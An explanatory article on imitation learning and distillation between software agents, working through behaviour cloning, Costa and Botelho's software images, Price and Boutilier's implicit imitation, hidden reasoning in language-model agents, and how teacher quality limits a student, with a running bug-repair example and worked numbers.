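# Imitation learning for passing knowledge between agents: how it is used and what it assumes

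## What it means for one agent to learn by copying another

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acquires a skill from records of how another agent behaves. The term at first covered techniques for mimicking people, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025). Researchers now apply it to any demonstrator that has the skill, human or artificial. The agent that supplies the behaviour is the teacher, and the agent that learns from it is the student, though many papers call the teacher an expert or demonstrator and the student a learner or apprentice. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines a teacher as any agent that provides information on how to act, and does not require it to have expert knowledge.

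Both agents can be programs. Much recent work concerns language models that write software. A strong model tries to fix bugs in real projects, and a second model trains on records of those attempts.

### The vocabulary, with one bug as the example

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes an environment and acts in it to reach a goal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that must update a software project to work with a new release of a library without breaking anything else. The agent runs the project's tests and traces the failure to a function that the new release no longer contains. It replaces the function everywhere with its apparent successor. One test now passes, but the full suite shows that the change broke something else. The agent then reverts the change, writes a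 small wrapper that adapts the new function to the way the project used the old one, and reruns all the tests, which pass.

Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the harness picks the commands out of the model's text, runs them and adds the results to the end of what the model reads next.

The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. Strictly, it includes everything that could affect what happens next, including every installed package, and a language model never sees all of it. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* therefore separates the environment's state from the context, which holds only the history visible to the model. For a language-model agent, "state" in practice means the task plus the interaction so far. An action is what the agent does at one step, such as running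 the tests, opening a file or changing a line. Coding agents usually write some reasoning before the command, and *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) treats the two together as one response.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given state, usually expressed as a probability for each action. Just after the full test suite has exposed the damage, the teacher's policy might be to revert with probability 0.7, read the failing test with probability 0.2 and keep editing with probability 0.1. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions from one attempt. The horizon is the number of steps in the trajectory, which is six in this case.

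A reward is a number that scores what happened at a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt. For bug repair, a simple choice is a reward of 1 at the end if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, so the attempt above earns a return of 1. The agent's choices and the environment's responses both involve chance, so Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, judge a policy π by its expected return J(π), which is its average return over possible attempts.

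*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts traditional training on single replies, where an episode has a horizon of one because it starts with a prompt and ends with the response, with training an agent, which acts over many steps in a world that its own actions change. If a student agent makes a mistake at step two, it may face a situation at step three that appears in none of the recordings it learned from.

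### The behaviour-cloning objective

The simplest way to copy is behaviour cloning, supervised training of the student to predict the teacher's recorded actions. The trainer cuts the trajectories into pairs, each consisting of a state s and the action a that the teacher took there. Given N pairs, training adjusts the student's policy π to make this average as small as possible:

L(π) = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

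Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action in that state. At a probability of 1 the term is zero, and as the probability falls towards 0 the term grows without limit. Three steps of the repair, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms, come out like this:

| State | Teacher's action | Student's probability before training | Loss | Student's probability after training | Loss |
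|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New release installed, no tests run | Run the tests | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Broad swap has broken something | Revert the swap | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Swap reverted | Write a wrapper | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 1.07 | | 0.32 |

Before training, the rollback accounts for more than two thirds of the total loss because the untrained student would hardly ever choose it. The total loss also corresponds to the chance that the student, placed in these three states, makes the teacher's choice every time. This chance is the product of the three probabilities, and it rises from 4 per cent before training to 38 per cent after.

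A language model writes an action as a string of tokens, or word fragments, and the action's probability is the product of the token probabilities. If the command to revert takes three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the action has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.30, as in the table. Builders of language models call this procedure supervised fine-tuning. According to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), the dominant pattern is that a strong teacher acts and the student trains on the full text the teacher produced. The student has to predict the teacher's next move, but the environment supplies test output and file contents, so these can stay in the record as context without becoming targets.

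The formula does not include the return. As Foster and colleagues set out, the trainer wants a small gap between J(teacher) and J(student), and behaviour cloning pursues this indirectly, by matching the teacher's actions in the states the teacher visited. Their definition lets the teacher be any policy, good or bad. The student is therefore trained to copy the mistaken swap in the example as much as the wrapper that worked, unless someone removes the swap or gives it less weight. *From Patches to Trajectories* notes that student coding agents inherit the flaws in the intermediate steps along with the successful result.

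The loss cannot always reach zero either. Suppose the teacher, in ten recordings of the same state, reverts seven times, reads the failing test twice and edits once. The best possible student gives those three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its average loss is still 0.80. With enough recordings, behaviour cloning therefore learns how often the teacher takes each action. If the teacher discloses its probabilities, the student gets the same three numbers from a single visit to the state. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis reserve the name "knowledge distillation" for learning from these probabilities and distinguish it from imitation, but people who work on language models commonly use "distillation" for training on a teacher's plain outputs as well.

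### Why skill travels through behaviour

Both agents are software, which is easy to duplicate. If the student can run the teacher's model at an acceptable cost, duplicating that model is better than copying the teacher's behaviour. Duplication becomes a problem when the two agents differ.

The usual way to combine the weights of several models is to average each parameter across the models. This makes sense only if a given parameter does the same job in every model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists identical architectures with matching parameters as the assumption behind averaging. It adds that averaging works because models tuned from a common starting point tend to stay close enough for the points between them to be good models too. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) finds that merging methods overwhelmingly assume the same initial weights,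 the same architecture and often the same tokenizer. *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (2026), however, presents a method that injects the parameters of specialised models into a differently built recipient without any training.

Rules and other explicit knowledge face a similar obstacle. In *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images*, Costa and Botelho (2014) considered societies of software agents, including older systems, that share some features but represent the world internally in their own ways. They argue that direct transfer between such agents is impossible or at least very difficult, but that an observer can interpret what it sees in its own terms. The argument also applies to language models, since a command to run the tests means the same thing to models from different families. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026)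 recorded GLM-5.1 five times on each of 300 software issues and used the same trajectories to train two students from other model families, one with 124 billion parameters and one with 14 billion.

The teacher may also be closed, meaning that outsiders can send it requests and read its answers but cannot inspect its weights. For *SWE-Next* (2026), which builds training tasks from real code repositories, researchers had two closed models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, solve tasks and selected 3,700 of the trajectories for training. Some copying is done against the owner's will. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies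 Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six companies of the practice. Even then, as a commentary from LawAI points out, the copier downloads neither weights nor source code, and the model remains a black box to it.

Still, a record of behaviour shows only what the teacher did on the tasks it was given. For example, if the teacher fixed every bug in the collection with its first patch, the student can't learn from the record how the teacher recovers from a bad patch, even if the teacher is excellent at it.

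### Learning from reward alone

In reinforcement learning, the student needs no teacher. It acts, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards actions that led to a higher return. Getting started is difficult because early rewards can be rare. An untrained student that repairs one bug in 200 needs 200 attempts on average to get its first reward of 1, and it cannot tell from that reward which of its steps deserved the credit. One recorded repair gives it a target at every step. Foster and colleagues list avoiding this search as a main reason to prefer imitation, along with the fact that tasks in many domains are easy to demonstrate but hard to express as a reward.

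Software is slightly unusual because tests provide a ready-made reward, and the drawback of imitation is clearer there. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, says that imitation can teach whatever a teacher can demonstrate, but not what people can judge but not demonstrate, and that a student trained to imitate can at best match its teacher. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis agree that imitation is not designed to surpass the teacher, though they include methods that do so by adding another mechanism to refine the policy.

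### Sharing notes, skills and workflows

An agent can also pass on what it has learned without any retraining. The teacher in the example could write a note telling the student to reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run the full suite, and roll back if something breaks. Whether this counts as the same kind of learning depends on the definition. Luo and colleagues define agent distillation broadly, as the persistent incorporation of knowledge from a teacher into a student agent to make the student more competent on later tasks.

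Their survey divides an agent into a model, reusable artifacts and a harness, and classifies methods by where the knowledge ends up. The debugging strategy could enter the model's parameters through training. It could become an artifact, such as a written skill or a script that the student looks up. Or it could go into the harness as a rule that blocks every patch until the full suite has run. The survey classifies components by what they do, not by their file format. An adapter (a small set of extra weights) belongs to the model even if it is stored in a separate file, a callable script is an artifact, and the logic that decides when to call the script is part of the harness.

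"Persistent" in the definition means that the knowledge has to remain available after the teacher has gone. Luo and colleagues therefore do not count a note that sits in the student's prompt for one task and then disappears as distillation, even if it helps the student with that task. An agent can also be its own teacher if it extracts lessons from its earlier attempts and keeps them.

In this scheme, behaviour cloning uses a set of trajectories as evidence and changes the model. Luo and colleagues recommend changing the parameters for behaviour that the agent needs often and quickly, artifacts for exact or changing knowledge that people may want to inspect, and the harness for conditions that must hold regardless of the model's output. A written note is easier to correct than behaviour learned in the weights when the library changes again, but the student has to find and interpret the note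 each time.

### Main uses

One reason to train a model to copy another is that the original is too slow or expensive to use widely. A large model may repair bugs well, for example, but take too long or cost too much to run on every project. Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The teacher can also be a slow planning algorithm instead of a neural network, supplying examples for a compact network that answers in a fixed time. Developers without a strong model of their own may also copy a system to gain its skill when they cannot obtain its weights.

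Imitation also speeds up reinforcement learning by making the student competent enough to start earning reward. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) observes that reinforcement-learning methods for coding agents typically still rely on starting from a strong supervised model. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent had to imitate well-formed examples before its attempts were orderly enough to grade.

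Imitation can also merge specialists, such as an agent that is good at finding faults and another that is good at writing tests. If both began as copies of one model, averaging their weights may be enough. *ACLArena* (2026) subtracts the shared starting weights from each specialist's weights, multiplies each difference by a coefficient, and adds the results back to the starting weights, with no further training. If the specialists began as different models, a single student can learn from recordings of each one's behavior.

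### What copying assumes

A low loss on the recordings yields a good student only if several conditions hold, and papers often leave some of them unstated. One is that the observed agents perform only actions relevant to the task. Costa and Botelho say openly that they arranged for this, as in every approach they surveyed. Foster and colleagues formally state another condition, "realizability", which requires the set of policies open to the student to include the teacher's. A third is that the recordings cover the states the student will reach. A body of research addresses this condition, because a student's small errors can accumulate as they carry it away from the recorded states. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the teacher labels the states that the student itself reaches.

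| Assumption | In the bug-repair example |
|---|---|
| The teacher is competent | It usually arrives at a correct repair, by steps worth repeating |
| The teacher is doing the relevant task | It is repairing bugs, and so will the student |
| The teacher's actions are visible | The record holds its commands and edits, not just the final files |
| The student can perform the actions | Its harness offers the same tools or close equivalents |
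| The recordings cover the states the student will meet | They include broken patches and error messages as well as smooth repairs |
| The student can represent the teacher's policy | Its model can tell apart the situations in which the teacher acts differently |

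## Making the teacher's behaviour visible and usable to the student

Behaviour cloning requires recorded pairs of states and actions. A camera may be enough to record them from a robot. Software agents have no bodies, so one agent cannot ordinarily distinguish another from the rest of a program, let alone watch it choose an action. According to Costa and Botelho, almost all learning software has therefore learned from changes it observed in the environment.

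Changes in the environment can be ambiguous, though. Costa and Botelho imagine two actions that each remove a number from a shared environment. One adds the number to the agent's private memory and the other subtracts it. Both change the environment in the same way, so a student that sees only the environment can't learn when to use each one. Their solution covers the whole process of copying, from finding a teacher to acting without one.

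### The software image

Every agent in their design publishes a description of itself, called the software image. A student observes a teacher by reading this description. The teacher carries on with its task and does nothing to help.

The static part of the image lists the agent's sensors, its actuators and the actions they can perform, and its "visible attributes", which are the aspects of its internal state that its designers chose to expose. The dynamic part supplies snapshots of the agent as it works. Each snapshot is in effect a state-action pair, recording one action with the sensor readings and visible attribute values under which the agent chose it. The agent also keeps a limited history of old snapshots, so a newcomer can read them at once instead of waiting to see the same behaviour.

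The snapshots record the conditions as the teacher's sensors reported them. The student therefore does not need access to the teacher's environment, which may belong to a separate process, but it could not interpret the readings without the same kinds of sensors. Costa and Botelho also give the agents a shared vocabulary, so that each sensor or action has the same name for all of them.

To find a teacher, the student looks through a registry of software images and compares their static parts with its own. If the student has a list of what the task requires, the static parts need only share the items on that list; otherwise they must be identical. The student then reads the chosen teacher's history and subscribes to notices of new snapshots, which wait in a buffer until it has finished with the old ones. It can pick a different teacher for each period of observation, since another one may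 have met other situations. The comparison establishes that the student could perform the teacher's actions, but doesn't measure how well the teacher performs the task.

### Recall, classification and confidence

The student stores what it reads as a tree. Each node pairs conditions with an action, and the branches lead to what came next. The student can retrieve an action from this memory in two ways.

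The recall method uses the order of events. The student looks up the stored experience that matches its last action and the conditions at that time. If none matches exactly, it uses the most similar experience with the same action. It then considers the actions that came next, and gives each a reliability score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of that action's stored conditions that match the present ones. The classification method ignores order and uses an existing algorithm, KStar, to find the stored conditions closest to the present ones and propose the action stored with them.

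Each method also has a weight, which rises when its best proposal turns out to be appropriate and falls when it doesn't. The student multiplies each proposal's reliability by its method's weight and chooses the proposal with the highest score. For example, a recall proposal with reliability 0.7 and weight 0.5 scores 0.35, so the student would instead choose a classification proposal with reliability 0.6 and weight 0.7, which scores 0.42.

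While it is still watching, the student uses the same mechanism to work out what it would have done at each snapshot, and compares its proposal with the teacher's action. A match raises a running confidence score by the reliability of the proposal, and a mismatch lowers it by the same amount, so a wrong proposal with reliability 0.8 lowers the score by 0.8. The student starts acting when the score passes an upper threshold and goes back to watching when it drops below a lower one.

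Once the student starts acting, it can no longer compare its choices with a teacher's. Its confidence then falls only if something prevents an action from executing properly, so a wrong action that executes properly can go unnoticed. Costa and Botelho acknowledge this and allow for outside evaluators, though they used none in their experiments. The student also goes back to watching, whatever its confidence score, after a run of failures under conditions it never saw a teacher face.

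If the upper threshold is too low, the student acts before it has learned enough, and if it is too high, the student spends its time watching. When the two thresholds are close together, the slightest error sends the student back to watching, but when they are far apart, mistakes take longer to discover. The best pair in the first experiment was 10 and 15.

### Two experiments

That experiment gave each agent a virtual hand with five fingers and required it to show numbers from one to five in sign language. A generator supplied the numbers and stopped from time to time until the agent reset it. If the hand showed two and the next number was one, the efficient move was to lower the middle finger. Costa and Botelho ran 100 simulations of 4,000 steps in each of two settings.

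When the student's generator produced the same sequence as the teachers' generators, all of the student's actions were appropriate. When the sequences differed, 92.95 per cent were appropriate (standard deviation 7.73 percentage points), even though the world was small, with five fingers and a reset button. The student also spent far longer learning with different sequences, about 135 seconds against 1.6, and relied more on classification, whose average weight rose from 0.49 to 0.68.

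The second experiment used the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a slope has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. Costa and Botelho compared their copying student with one that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring. Each simulation had 50,000 attempts, and an attempt ended when the car reached the summit or after 500 steps.

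| | Teacher | Copying student | Q-learning student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts until first success | 1 | 1 | 105 |
| Actions until first success | 136 | 278 | 52,471 |
| Successes in 50,000 attempts | 50,000 | 50,000 | 49,895 |
| Average steps per attempt | 136 | 136.01 | 229.92 |
| Time per step (milliseconds) | 0.28 | 4.94 | 0.31 |

The Q-learning student took 52,471 steps to reach its first success and the copying student took 278, a ratio of nearly 190 to 1. One climb takes 136 steps and the copying student succeeded at its first attempt, so it probably spent about half of its 278 steps watching. The Q-learning student spent nearly all of its steps on attempts that ran out of time, since 105 attempts of 500 steps come to 52,500. Because the copying student took about 16 times as long over each step, its lead in time to the first success was only about 4.4 to 1.

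The Q-learning student also received a reward only at the summit, so until it got there by luck, it had no feedback on its progress. Costa and Botelho chose this scheme because finer rewards would have required a supervisor, and they wanted to compare students that had none. But the copying student had a teacher that could choose the right moment and direction for every push, which is much more help than a supervisor would give through intermediate rewards.

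The table leaves out the actions needed to train that teacher. If it had been trained with Q-learning, the total for a single student would have been at least 52,471 actions plus 278, slightly more than without copying. For ten students, the total would have been about 55,000 actions, compared with 525,000 without copying. Copying therefore saves actions when a good teacher already exists or when many students learn from the same one.

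Conditions were favourable in other ways too. The teachers performed only actions that belonged to the task. Each simulation had only one student, so it could not copy another beginner by mistake. The student's software image also had the same constituents as its teachers'. In the mountain car task, the teachers were optimal and started from the same points as the student. A student that simply replayed what it saw there would have done well. The mountain car result therefore shows how much searching a good recording can save, but the 92.95 per cent from the virtual hand is better evidence of learning beyond replay.

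### Learning when the actions are hidden

A software image requires the teacher's designers to cooperate. Agents from different developers may have no common protocol, and a competitor has no reason to publish its actions. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Price and Boutilier (2011; first published in 2003) asked what a student can learn if it sees only how the teacher's state changes. They call the teacher a mentor, even if it is unwilling to teach.

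The method relies on the value of a state, V(s), which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A reinforcement learner can estimate these values by repeating a calculation known as a Bellman backup:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σₜ P(t | s, a) · V(t)

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, γ is a discount factor below 1, and P(t | s, a) is the estimated probability that action a leads from s to t. The learner computes the average value of the next state for each of its actions and keeps the highest. Early in training this works badly because the learner has tried few actions and its estimates of P are little better than guesses.

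The student can, however, count where the teacher went. If it saw the teacher leave a state ten times and arrive in the same next state nine times, it estimates a probability of 0.9 for that transition without any idea of which action produced it. Price and Boutilier add this estimate to the calculation as one more option, which gives the augmented Bellman backup:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max { maxₐ Σₜ P_student(t | s, a) · V(t), Σₜ P_teacher(t | s) · V(t) }

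Suppose a student that repairs bugs can see successive versions of the teacher's project but not the commands that produced them. In state s, an edit has broken the project. The next state is either a clean project, with a value of 0.8, or one that is still broken, with a value of 0.2. The reward in s is 0 and γ is 0.9.

| Option in state s | Estimated chance of a clean project | Average value of the next state | After discounting |
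|---|---|---|---|
| Student edits again | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.234 |
| Student uses a command it has hardly tried | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.342 |
| Whatever the teacher did | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.666 |

The augmented backup gives the broken state a value of 0.666, compared with 0.342 under the ordinary backup. States that lead there also rise in value, so the student no longer avoids the whole area. It still has to find out how the teacher got out. It first tries the action whose estimated results look most like the teacher's, here the little-used command, and keeps exploring. If the command restores the project nine times in ten, the student's own estimate reaches 0.9 and the extra term no longer has any effect.

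The method is justified as long as the student can do whatever the teacher does. The teacher's unknown action is then one of the student's own, so adding it to the list leaves the true values unchanged and only helps the student reach them sooner. In a maze of 25 by 25 cells with a winding solution of 133 steps, Price and Boutilier's student needed about 20,000 steps to learn a reliable route, while an otherwise identical agent without a teacher needed about 200,000. In another test, the student pieced together a route from two teachers, neither of which was travelling between the student's start and goal.

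### When the observations mislead

A skilled teacher never visits most states, so the student can only guess what the teacher would do in them. Price and Boutilier therefore add a confidence test. The student computes one value for the state from its own experience and another from the teacher's transitions, subtracts from each a penalty proportional to its uncertainty, and uses the value that is higher after the penalty.

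If the penalty in the example is twice the standard deviation, the student's own value of 0.342, with a deviation of 0.05, becomes 0.242. The teacher's value of 0.666, with the same deviation, becomes 0.566, which is higher, so the student uses it. If the student has seen the teacher in this state only once and the deviation is 0.25, the teacher's value drops to 0.166, and the student relies on its own experience.

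To check this, Price and Boutilier placed large rewards inside walled islands that no agent could enter, and had the teacher walk around the outside so that its path gave no evidence about whether the islands could be entered. A student without the test kept getting stuck beside the islands because its initial guesses allowed for the teacher having some unknown move that led inside. A student with the test escaped every time and did only slightly worse than an agent with no teacher.

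More observation does not help, however, if the teacher can do things that the student can't. The student may be certain, and correct, that the teacher moves from s to t, yet keep returning to s to attempt a move it doesn't have. Price and Boutilier, in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions*, mention the practical case of a controller for a newly upgraded group of lifts that could learn from the old group's controller.

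Their remedy is a feasibility test. For each of its own actions, the student compares the probability of reaching each possible next state with the probability it has estimated for the teacher, and scales the difference by the uncertainty. A single difference too large to be due to chance rules out that action as a match for the teacher's. Because the student makes several comparisons at once, it requires stronger evidence for each one. If it rules out all of its actions, it marks the teacher's move as infeasible in that state and goes back to the ordinary backup there. Until it has enough data for the test, it assumes that it can do what the teacher does. If this makes it overrate a state, it tends to visit that state and collect the data it needs to correct the mistake.

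In the experiment, the teacher could move north, south, east and west on a 10-by-10 grid, while the students could move north, south, north-east and south-west. A student without the feasibility test occasionally reached the goal but often got stuck on a move it could not make, and in the long run it did worse than an agent with no teacher. A student with the test learned fastest of the three.

A student that drops every infeasible move can lose useful guidance, because it may be able to reach the same result another way. A student that cannot go east can go north-east and then south. A coding student whose harness has no revert command may be able to read the old version of a file and write it back. Price and Boutilier's *k*-step repair looks for such detours. When a move proves infeasible, the student checks in its own model whether some sequence of at most *k* actions rejoins the teacher's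 path further on. If so, it can drop the teacher's estimate safely. If not, it keeps the estimate for now, so that the state stays attractive, and explores nearby with short random walks. After *n* failed searches it gives up.

They tested this with *k* set to 3 on a grid with a river three cells wide, where each step in the water carried a penalty of 0.2 and the goal on the far bank gave a reward of 1. The teacher crossed with a move that the students lacked. The student without repair entered the water, found that it couldn't copy the move, and then avoided the river and therefore the goal. The student with repair kept losing reward until it found a detour by chance, then quickly settled on the best route. An agent with no teacher found the goal in only one of ten runs.

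### How good the teacher has to be

Implicit imitation requires less of the teacher than behaviour cloning does. The student judges the teacher's transitions by its own reward function, so it has no reason to follow the teacher to states it doesn't value. In one of Price and Boutilier's mazes, the teacher was pursuing its own goal and took a dangerous shortcut. The student first learned a long, safe route to a different goal, then began using the shortcut and reached that goal almost twice as often.

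The teacher has to visit states that matter to the student and follow a policy that doesn't change over time. Price and Boutilier assume an expert teacher, and the teachers in their experiments were close to optimal, making random moves only about one per cent of the time. In theory, a student that explores enough will find the best policy even with a poor teacher, but designers cut exploration short to benefit from the teacher early, and the student may then keep the teacher's mediocre policy. Price and Boutilier reply that a workable solution is better than none, and that a student facing a problem hard enough to need a teacher would probably not have found anything better by itself.

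How much the student needs to explore depends on where its best policy differs from the teacher's. Price and Boutilier measure this with fracture, the average distance from a state where the best actions differ to the nearest state where they agree. Fracture is higher when the disagreements form one long stretch than when they are many and small. With the same exploration setting, the student found its optimal route in nine runs out of ten when fracture was 0.5, and in none when it was 1.7.

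The remaining assumptions are more demanding. The student must see the teacher's complete state, share the teacher's state space or have a known mapping to it, know its own reward function beforehand, and be able to practise. The original method also keeps a table with an entry for every state, which rules out large problems. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with a neural network. Their student infers the teacher's missing actions from its own exploration, and stops following the recordings when it estimates that it can do better. They report returns up to 130 per cent higher than those of a standard deep Q-learning agent. A second version handles teachers whose available actions differ from the student's, and learned up to 64 per cent faster than the baselines. Feasibility testing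 and *k*-step repair had already addressed such teachers on small grids, although the paper describes the problem as new to implicit imitation.

### Copying effects, and leaving out what cannot be copied

A student without a reward function can aim to reproduce the teacher's effects on the environment. Baram and Mannor (2019), in *Inspiration Learning through Preferences*, train a classifier to distinguish the teacher's state changes from the student's, and reward the student when its changes resemble the teacher's. The classifier doesn't use actions, so a robot arm on a desk could learn from a person how to lift a box. The approach suits tasks whose result lies in the environment, but not tasks like dancing, where the goal is the movement itself. The student is also rewarded for reproducing a teacher's pointless detours, because it lacks the reward function of its own that protected it from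 them in implicit imitation.

Another option is to score the demonstrations before training. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021), the student tries to follow each demonstration in a simulator, using a learned model that predicts which action would take it from one state to the next. The further it strays from the recorded path, the lower the demonstration's feasibility score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Cao and Sadigh multiply this by a quality score, and training draws more often on demonstrations with a high product.

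In some tests, which used two simulated bodies (a swimmer and a four-legged walker), only one per cent of the 1,000 demonstrations came from an optimal agent with the student's own body. Half of the rest came from poor agents with the same body, and half from optimal agents with a different one. Weighting by both scores worked better than weighting by either alone, so even an excellent demonstration can be of little use to a student that can't move that way. The method needs a simulator for the student and a known return for each demonstration.

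### Language-model agents that hide their reasoning

A language-model agent's commands are easy to record, since they are text and the harness logs them anyway. But many providers show only a summary of the reasoning behind each command, so the designers again decide what the student can see. A student that trains on the commands alone learns what to type next without the reasoning that led to it.

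Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, treat the visible commands as a hint and let the student supply the reasoning. They collect successful trajectories from a strong agent, strip out everything except the actions, and place these in the prompt of the model they want to train. With the hint in its prompt, that model serves as the teacher and writes its own reasoning on the way to a solution. The same model without the hint is the student. Training improves both at once, in proportions set by a number α between 0 and 1:

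J = α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student

The teacher's part is its expected reward minus a penalty for behaving differently from the student. The penalty keeps the teacher from using its hint in ways the student could never follow. The student's part trains the student to reproduce the teacher's attempts in proportion to the reward they earned, again with a penalty for behaving differently from the teacher.

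To test their method, Penaloza and colleagues collected successful recordings of DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, 15,885 of customer-service tasks for a shop and 1,986 of travel planning. The model's reasoning is open, so they could withhold it from their own method and give it to the competing one, the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Their method still performed better. At least on tasks like these, a student can therefore make up for the missing reasoning, but the method requires an environment that rewards the student as it practises, as well as the recordings.

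Penaloza and colleagues also compared three forms of hint: complete tool calls, tool names without their arguments, and the model's own summary of the strong agent's attempt. Which form worked best depended on α and on how much each hint changed what the model would have done unaided.

### Different tools and tokenizers

If the harnesses differ, the recordings contain commands that the student cannot issue. A teacher may edit files by submitting a patch, while the student's harness only offers a text-replacement tool. Costa and Botelho's matching rule would exclude this teacher. A trainer can instead translate each patch into one or more replacements, much as *k*-step repair replaces one impossible move with several possible ones. The translation may be wrong, so it makes sense to replay the translated trajectory in the student's harness and compare the project files after every step.

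The outputs need the same care as the commands. If the teacher's harness shows the whole test log and the student's shows only the last fifty lines, training on the original log prepares the student for states it will never see. Replaying the trajectory in the student's harness also solves this, because that harness then produces the outputs. However, the replay can reveal that the teacher based its next edit on a line that the student's harness cuts off.

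If the trainer only wants to clone recorded text, the teacher and student can use different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). The student's tokenizer splits the text again, and training continues as usual.

Differences in how the teacher and student split text into tokens cause difficulty when the trainer wants to use the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher writes "revert" as two tokens, "re" and "vert", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the student writes it as a single token with a probability of 0.6. The trainer can compare the probabilities of the whole word, 0.72 and 0.6, because both models finish it at the same point in the text. But after "re" the teacher also gives probabilities for other continuations, and the student has no matching position at which to learn them. The student therefore misses some of the information that the teacher's probabilities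 add to its plain text.

### Teachers that see more than the student

A mismatch in information is the hardest to repair. Suppose the teacher receives a note naming the file with the bug, but the student does not. Half the bugs are in file A and half in file B, and the teacher always opens the right file at once. The student sees the same bug report in both cases, so the best it can do under the behaviour-cloning loss is to open each file with probability 0.5. Its average loss at this step stays at 0.69 however many recordings it gets. The student could have found the right file with a quick search of the code, but the teacher never needed to search, so the recordings contain no search for the student to copy.

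Price and Boutilier cited earlier findings that learning from perfect oracles can be disastrous for this reason. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models, showing that the best student reproduces the average of the teacher's choices over everything the teacher might have seen. In the paper's experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters continued from failed attempts at reasoning problems. It recovered a correct answer in 77 per cent of cases when it could see the reference solution and in 37 per cent when it could not. On attempts that had gone well so far, the difference was only 4 percentage points. The teacher's corrections therefore depend most on the hidden information in the states where the student needs help, and the paper predicts that training on them can make the student less certain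 of its choices.

Extra information can still help, depending on what it is. *DOPD* (2026) compares several kinds for language models. Students whose teacher saw the final answer did worse than students whose teacher saw nothing extra. The largest gains, of 8.3 and 10.4 points, came from high-level hints for each step that left out the detailed working. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, ranks extra information by how much of the solution it presupposes, since the student may memorise that part instead of learning from it. On this ranking, a reference patch shown to a coding teacher is among the riskier kinds. The review adds that the same information can harm models trained to reason at length and help models trained only to follow instructions.

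Trainers can also limit when the better-informed teacher intervenes. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes a method for agents that operate a phone, in which the teacher sees the screenshot that comes after the current step. Training uses the teacher's choice only where the student failed and the teacher recovered the correct action. However, the student still has to guess when the correct action can be inferred only from the next screenshot, which it doesn't see.

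## Judging whether a teacher is worth copying

Even a student that can see and reproduce everything its teacher does will perform badly if the teacher is bad at the task. Guarantees for imitation learning don't rule this out, because they concern only the gap between J(teacher) and J(student). For example, a student that perfectly copies a teacher that fixes one bug in ten has a gap of zero.

### Where the quality assumption enters

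The trainer usually cares about the distance between the student and the best possible policy, which has two parts:

J(best) − J(student) = [J(best) − J(teacher)] + [J(teacher) − J(student)]

If the best policy scores 100, the teacher 80 and the student 74, the student falls short by 26 points, 20 from the teacher's own shortfall and 6 from copying error. More recordings or a larger student can reduce the 6, but ordinary cloning cannot reduce the 20. Taking a small copying error as proof of a good student therefore assumes that the teacher is good.

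*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) gives all three figures for a simulated clinic. Four doctors are available for about 100 callers, and the agent must accept or refuse each caller immediately. Urgent patients tend to call late, and the penalty for refusing one is 200, compared with 50 for anyone else. At every call, the teacher simulates 30 ways the day might continue and solves an optimisation problem across them. The student is a small neural network trained to copy the teacher's decisions from 4,000 simulated days.

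A planner that knows in advance who will call has an average cost of 1,299.2, compared with 1,647.2 for the teacher and 1,678.5 for the student. The student's cost is 379.3 higher than the planner's, and 348.0 of that gap comes from the teacher and only 31.3 from copying. However, no real receptionist knows who will call, so part of the 348.0 is unavoidable. A fair judgment would compare the teacher with the best that an agent with the student's information could do. That figure is usually unknown, so trainers make do with the strongest agent they can find.

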